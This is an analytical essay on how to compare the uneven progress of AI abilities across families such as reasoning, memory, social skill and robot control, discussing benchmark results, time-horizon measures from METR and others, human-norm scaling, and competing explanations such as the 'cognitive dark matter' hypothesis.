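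PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 recently sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A live production line is harder than a laboratory demonstration because nobody arranges the parts to suit the robot and the line has to keep moving.

The figure is hard to interpret without more detail. It could refer to single parts or complete batches, and a robot that gets help after a mistake may succeed more often than one that works alone. If it refers to single parts and failures are independent, the robot would get through ten parts in a row about 66% of the time and fifty in a row about 13% of the time. The report gives no speed and no error rate for human workers. Conventional industrial robots have long sorted parts too, so comparing the new model with one of them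 would help show what it adds.

Sorting parts is also only a small part of what hands can do. It sits around the first two levels of the OECD's manipulation scale. A 96% success rate at sorting parts is very little evidence of whether a robot could set a table or unload a dishwasher, which are at levels 3 and 4.

### The OECD's ratings

The OECD's experts rated all nine of their scales as of November 2024, from 1 to 5:

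| Rating | Scales |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; vision; knowledge, learning and memory |
| 2 | Problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; robotic intelligence |

Some of these ratings are probably out of date, and there seems to be no revised set. The experts put problem solving at level 2 before most reasoning models appeared and before any of the ARC-AGI-2 or FrontierMath results above. Both benchmarks cover narrow kinds of problem, so the new scores don't translate directly into a new level. The experts would have to judge whether the same systems are also reliable on the untidy problems that the higher levels describe.

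The manipulation rating may be less out of date, since the Mercedes result roughly matches level 2. The social rating is the hardest to update, because the persuasion results count towards the problem-solving scale and the social interaction scale requires a body, which a chatbot still lacks.

### The evidence by family

| Family | Best recent evidence | Human reference | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
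| Verbal knowledge | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 99% on AIQ vocabulary (2026) | Wechsler norms, for 2024 models only | Too easy to separate models |
| Reasoning on new problems | GPT-6 Astra, 95% on ARC-AGI-2 (September 2026) | About 60% for the average participant | Developer's own figure; format long known |
| Mathematics | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (September 2026) | None | Problem set changed; now saturated |
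| Recall within an input | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100% on lists of up to 1,600 items (2026) | People manage up to nine digits from memory | The model can see the list |
| Memory across sessions | **No good test** | None | Product features may supply the memory |
| Executive functions | Several models in the human range on card sorting (2026) | 11 young adults | Tiny sample; picture versions still hard for many models |
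| Learning, attention, metacognition | **No good test**, despite the Kaggle competition | None | Existing tests mix these with reading and reasoning |
| Theory of mind | **No good test** | People often disagree with the answer keys | Unclear what a high score means |
| Persuasion | AI nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations (June 2026) | Debate champions and professional canvassers | May reflect knowledge more than social skill |
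| Sustained interaction | **No good test** | None | Simulated customers are a poor substitute |
| Vision and space | Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 80% on two AIQ picture tests (2026) | None for AIQ; 81% on Raven's matrices, where the best model scored 49% | Newest models lack human comparisons |
| Robot control | Gemini Robotics 2.5, 96% at sorting parts (2026) | None | One narrow task; "success" undefined |

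## Judging whether one family is advancing faster than another

From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score for completing visual patterns rose by 44 percentage points and the vocabulary score rose by two. Because the older model already scored 97% on vocabulary, these gains do not show that visual ability improved 22 times as much. To compare rates of progress, an evaluator needs a unit that means the same thing in both families. Several units are available, but none works in every case.

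### The same gain in four units

Suppose a model improves from 40% to 70% on both a reasoning test and a social test, and a later version reaches 90% on both. People average 50% on each test, and their scores follow a bell curve. Their standard deviation is 10 points on the reasoning test and 30 on the social test.

| Unit | Reasoning, 40% to 70% | Social, 40% to 70% | Reasoning, 70% to 90% | Social, 70% to 90% |
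|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Log odds | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Human standard deviations | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Human percentile | 16th to 98th | 37th to 75th | 98th to above 99.9th | 75th to 91st |

The two families advance at the same rate when measured in percentage points or log odds, but reasoning advances three times as fast when measured in human standard deviations. This is because people's reasoning scores vary less, so a 30-point gain on that test spans more standard deviations.

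At first, percentiles and standard deviations show the same family advancing faster, but later they show opposite results. As the model's scores rise from 70% to 90%, it overtakes another 16% of people in social ability but only about 2% in reasoning, where it had already passed almost everyone. Once a model outscores everybody, its percentile can't rise however much it improves.

Log odds allow for a test's ceiling, but they become unreliable close to it. Between the same two Gemini models, the score for finding what is missing from a picture rose from 55% to 80%, a gain of 1.2 in log odds. The vocabulary score rose from 97% to 99%, which is almost the same gain, 1.1. But the vocabulary test has 184 words, and two more mistakes by the newer model would have cut its gain to about 0.4. At 100% the log odds are infinite. Below that, they still work for a model that is better than any person,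 but they contain no information about people. They also depend on the test, because the same improvement in ability produces a larger gain if the questions are all about equally hard.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring a model's score in human standard deviations, by subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation. To stop a few superhuman scores from dominating the profile, they cap results at a limit, such as 3, which they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. With a cap of 3, the later reasoning gain in the invented example, from 2 to 4, would count as 1.

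Their worked example uses the AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark of coloured grids. The last column, which is not in their paper, applies the same formula to a perfect score:

| Human standard deviations from the average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 1.99 | 2.29 | 2.50 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | −1.02 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

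Morris and colleagues offer their figures only to illustrate the method, and the figures would make a poor basis for a claim about progress. By these figures, visual reasoning advanced five times as fast as mathematics, by 1.49 standard deviations against 0.30. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was so close to full marks on the AIME, the mathematics test, that its successor could have gained 0.51 at most. The human comparison groups also differ, since students have to qualify for the AIME, while ordinary adults did the visual grids. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME, so measuring against them would give both models a far larger lead in mathematics.

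### Time horizons in different domains

A scale based on how long tasks take people is slower to reach its ceiling, because evaluators can keep adding longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known measure of this kind. METR first measures how long each task takes skilled people. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, not the time the model spends working.

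For software tasks, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or every 89 days when calculated from 2024 onward.

METR compared time horizons across domains in July 2025. It found similar exponential growth outside software, but the horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR does not seem to have updated the comparison since, though other researchers have measured individual domains with somewhat different methods.

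*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models of June 2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes on offensive cybersecurity tasks, with a doubling time of about five months. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on software tasks. The gap is about four and a half doublings, so at that rate cybersecurity would need nearly two years to reach GPT-5's software horizon. A gap this large could exist even if both horizons were growing equally fast. Some of it may come from the testing conditions, because Peters gave models only one attempt at each task.

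*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives more recent figures for cybersecurity. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Two later models were well above both trends. An estimate that changes this much in three months can't support a claim that cybersecurity is advancing slightly faster or slower than another domain.

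Models had a much shorter time horizon on tasks that involve using a computer through its screen than on software tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people scored about 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best models at the time scored just over 40%, which suggests a horizon below two minutes, when the software horizon was roughly an hour. These scores are out of date, but they show how much the horizon can differ between two kinds of computer work.

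The evidence is therefore stronger for differences in ability level than for differences in rate of progress. One family can be years behind another and still have the same doubling time.

### Why doubling times can mislead

A short doubling time for task length can come from fast progress or from a test on which success hardly depends on task length. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers by 41 models to text-based work tasks. The raters had experience in the job, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The task length that frontier models could handle doubled every 2.7 months, while their failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve.

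Both figures come from the same answers. They look so different because success declined only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowers the log odds of success by 0.27 on the work tasks, compared with 1.08 in METR's software data. To double its task length, a model starting from a 60% success rate has to improve by about two percentage points on the work tasks, but by seven or eight on the software tasks.

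The two units can even disagree about which kind of success is improving faster:

| Standard of work | Doubling time of task length | Halving time of failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.7 months | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| Equal to an average worker | 2.4 months | 2.3 to 3.1 years |
| Better than an average worker | 1.6 months | 3.2 to 4.5 years |

Progress is faster at the higher standards only when it is measured by task length. Mertens and colleagues describe it as faster based on the shorter doubling times, but they should not rely on these because their preferred measure is the change in success rates.

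Horizons are also poorly suited to comparing groups of occupations. In about half of the 22 groups, the study found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success. If a model does equally well on short and long tasks, there is no length at which its success drops to 50%, so a doubling time is meaningless. But newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across most groups, which is some evidence that progress on text-based work has been fairly even.

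Equal doublings can also differ within one domain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced this with

log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where t is the human time, α the model's ability, and f a curve that can rise more steeply in some places than in others. The curve turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

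One suggestion is to plot the ability value α itself when a time horizon might mislead. On METR's tasks, this plot looks almost identical to the published chart after rescaling, so it still shows rapid progress overall. But α is measured in log odds and has no meaning in human terms. Like other ability values from item response theory, it also can't be compared between families.

### What the unit assumes about people

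METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. These professionals lack the background knowledge of a regular employee, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement, and METR relied on an expert's estimate instead.

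Averaging only the times of successful attempts hides some of the difficulty. If half the people fail a task and the rest take an hour, it counts as a one-hour task, just like one that everybody finishes in an hour. METR also does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work. It applies the same reasoning to searching a text of ten million words, so models that can do this no longer appear to have a superhuman time horizon for recall.

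Comparing families requires a stronger assumption, that time reflects difficulty about equally well in each. This seems doubtful for social and physical ability. An adult can tell in a second that a supplier is annoyed, while keeping the supplier's goodwill takes a year, most of it spent on other things. Helping someone get dressed takes only minutes but is at the top of the OECD's manipulation scale. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried its method on video understanding, human time predicted models' success so poorly that METR questioned whether the measure was sound there. Human time also can't measure ability above the human range, because there is no human time for a task that no person can do.

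An evaluator comparing two families can at least give both tests to the same people and the same models, avoid tests near their ceiling, and report the gains in more than one unit. If reasoning has gained more than social ability in both log odds and human standard deviations, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the unit. If the units disagree, the evaluator should say which decision the comparison is for. For example, an employer replacing a procedure may care most about how much failures drop, and not about the length of the tasks.

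### Four explanations for uneven progress

A family that is far ahead of another must have advanced faster at some point, unless it started earlier. One explanation for such a lead is that text is abundant. Developers train language models to predict web pages, books and transcripts, so models should be best at abilities that people exercise in writing. The early lead of verbal over visual ability fits this explanation well.

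The amount of text about a subject doesn't explain differences among text-based tasks. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, models succeeded on 49.8% of legal tasks and 69.0% of tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, even though law must be among the best-documented subjects. Lawyers may have stricter standards, and the legal tasks took people twice as long on average, but the amount of text is still evidently a poor guide to whether a professional will accept the work.

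Another explanation is that some answers can be checked automatically. A program can run a model's code or compare its answer with the correct one, and reward the model accordingly, millions of times without human involvement. Other outcomes can't be checked this way, such as whether a supplier will want to do business again next year. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more jagged, but they don't test the idea.

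Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that in March 2026, public models with good supporting software had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check. This is one person's judgement from a few demonstrations. METR's much shorter software horizons also come from automatically scored tasks, so ease of checking can't explain the whole difference.

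METR provides better evidence, finding that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. This could mean that training neglected whatever programs can't score, or that automatic scoring is too lenient and passes work that nobody would use. Models also appear to be improving on tasks without checkable answers. The work tasks that Mertens and colleagues used often had no single correct answer, yet success on tasks taking about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% between mid-2024 and late 2025.

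Developers' choice of benchmarks may also affect which families advance fastest, because developers improve what they measure. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) sorted the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used to present three models in late 2025, using a published list that groups abilities into three tiers. The tiers range from abilities that AI has mastered, such as understanding language, to those that researchers have rarely explored in AI, such as empathy and lifelong learning. Nearly all the benchmarks belonged to the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a customer-service benchmark.

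The result is partly circular, since a tier of rarely explored abilities will naturally have few benchmarks. A language model also did the sorting, and running it 50 times shows whether its answers are stable but not whether they are right. Neither problem affects the observation that developers publish few scores for social and emotional abilities. A family can also seem to advance because test questions leaked into the training data. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones.

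### The cognitive dark matter hypothesis

Mineault and colleagues trace the missing training signal to "cognitive dark matter", their term for brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour. For example, a published proof shows the steps that worked, but not how the mathematician noticed that an earlier attempt was going wrong or decided to abandon it. A model trained on the proof can therefore learn the steps without learning when to doubt them.

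Their list of such functions includes metacognition, flexibility when rules change, lifelong learning, understanding other people's minds and feelings, and abductive reasoning, which means inferring a possible new explanation from observations. To make these functions visible, they propose training models on three kinds of data: quantities inferred by fitting psychological models to behaviour, records of how people work (such as eye movements or thinking aloud), and brain recordings made during the same tasks.

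One example is a request for a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. Leading models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions, even though the page already used a chess library that could have checked them. In longer sessions, Anthropic's coding tool kept repeating a failed approach despite feedback. The example illustrates the hypothesis well but is weak evidence for it, because training on more chess problems might fix the fault.

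Mineault and colleagues also offer statistical evidence, based on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about 0.3 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time (its 50% horizon). For models since GPT-4, the ratio has stayed at about 0.2 while the 50% horizon has grown 240-fold. For people, the ratio is 0.04, so their success rate falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues attribute this slower decline to people monitoring their work and recovering from mistakes.

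A slow decline can have other causes, however. The human figure combines people of different skill, and the most skilled keep succeeding at long tasks after the others have started to fail. This slows the decline even if nobody corrects a mistake. On the work tasks of Mertens and colleagues, success declines so slowly that the same ratio for models would be far below 0.04, but this is unlikely to mean that models monitor themselves better than people do. The ratio seems to depend at least as much on the tasks as on metacognition.

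The four explanations make partly different predictions. Most of those below are inferences from the explanations, not forecasts that anyone has published:

| Explanation | Reasoning | Social ability | Physical ability | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant text | Fast where people write out their reasoning | Good advice, weaker live interaction | Slow | Good knowledge of facts, no help with learning after training |
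| Checkable answers | Fast in mathematics and code | Slow, unless the result can be counted | Fast in simulators | Fast, because recall is easy to check |
| Developers' benchmarks | Fast on whatever is well known | Slow until a prominent benchmark exists | Slow for developers of chatbots | Fast within an input, slow across sessions |
| Cognitive dark matter | Fast for deduction, slow for new explanations | Slow | Slow for touch and learning to move | Slow for lifelong learning |

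Social ability barely helps to distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict that it will lag in some way. The persuasion results are a little more informative. AI has succeeded at raising donations, which are easy to count, and this fits the checking explanation, although nobody has shown that developers trained the systems on donations.

How easily an ability can be checked probably doesn't fully explain how fast it advances. A program could easily verify whether a model remembers on Friday what it learned on Monday, yet GPT-5 got no points for memory across sessions in 2025. A model that isn't designed to store new experience can't acquire this ability through rewards alone.

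Progress on ARC-AGI-2 is a problem for the dark matter hypothesis. Mineault and colleagues treat the benchmark as a test of cognitive flexibility, and their August 2026 revision still cites the ARC-AGI series as something models struggle with. By then the best score was far above the average human participant's, and no developer is known to have used brain recordings to achieve it. Ordinary methods were enough once the benchmark became well known. Mineault and colleagues could answer that models learned to solve the puzzles without becoming more flexible in general. The very low first scores on ARC-AGI-3 would support that answer, but scores on that benchmark also rose quickly.

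The hypothesis may still hold for abilities that are harder to turn into puzzles. Mineault and colleagues accept that its central claim is untested and propose collecting about 500 hours of suitable brain and behaviour data before deciding whether to go further. A fair trial would train one model on these data and another on an equal amount of ordinary text about the same tasks. The hypothesis would gain real support if the first model improved much more than the second at, for example, noticing its own mistakes on new problems.

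### Whether the human yardstick creates the jaggedness

Any profile drawn against human norms shows the average person as a flat line, because that person by definition scores zero standard deviations from the average on every test. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, calling jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" and counting a model as smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as people in general.

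Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tests, with each score expressed as the number of human standard deviations from the human average. On the two tests above, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 1.50 and Gemini 3 Pro gets 0.91, so they describe the newer model as smoother. But a model with full marks on both tests would still get 0.47, because the maximum score is further above the human average on one test than on the other, measured in human standard deviations. An index above zero therefore doesn't always mean that a model has a weakness.

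Individual people are uneven too, and they are a better comparison than the average. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5 in people, about 7% of individuals would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, but only about 0.3% would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This calculation is only an illustration, because the human figures for the two tests come from different groups. The Wechsler norms, which come from a single sample, show that a gap between verbal and perceptual scores as wide as GPT-4o's is very rare.

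The objection is more serious when the question is which abilities lag. If adults name 98% of everyday objects correctly, with a standard deviation of one point, a model that names 95% is three standard deviations below average, although it gets 19 out of 20 right. Raising its score to 98% would count as much as the 30-point gain in reasoning described at the start. Human norms magnify shortfalls in whatever nearly everyone can do. That helps predict what will surprise users, but it is of little use in predicting how hard the remaining improvement will be.

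The comparison also works in reverse. If a typical 2024 language model were the norm, people would have an enormous strength in remembering what happened last week and a severe weakness in repeating long lists of digits. Both profiles are valid descriptions of how the two groups differ, and an evaluator who calls models jagged has chosen humans as the norm.

This choice doesn't affect what Mitchell calls "jagged" in the Yale Review essay, which is that models solve one problem and fail at a very similar one. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 with or without the remark about size. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such remarks added.

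An evaluator can confirm by arithmetic, without a human average, that the problem has the same answer with or without the added detail. Newer models may do better, which an evaluator can check by comparing how much each model's score drops when the detail is added. As with any altered question, people should take both versions too, in case the detail makes the problem harder for everyone.
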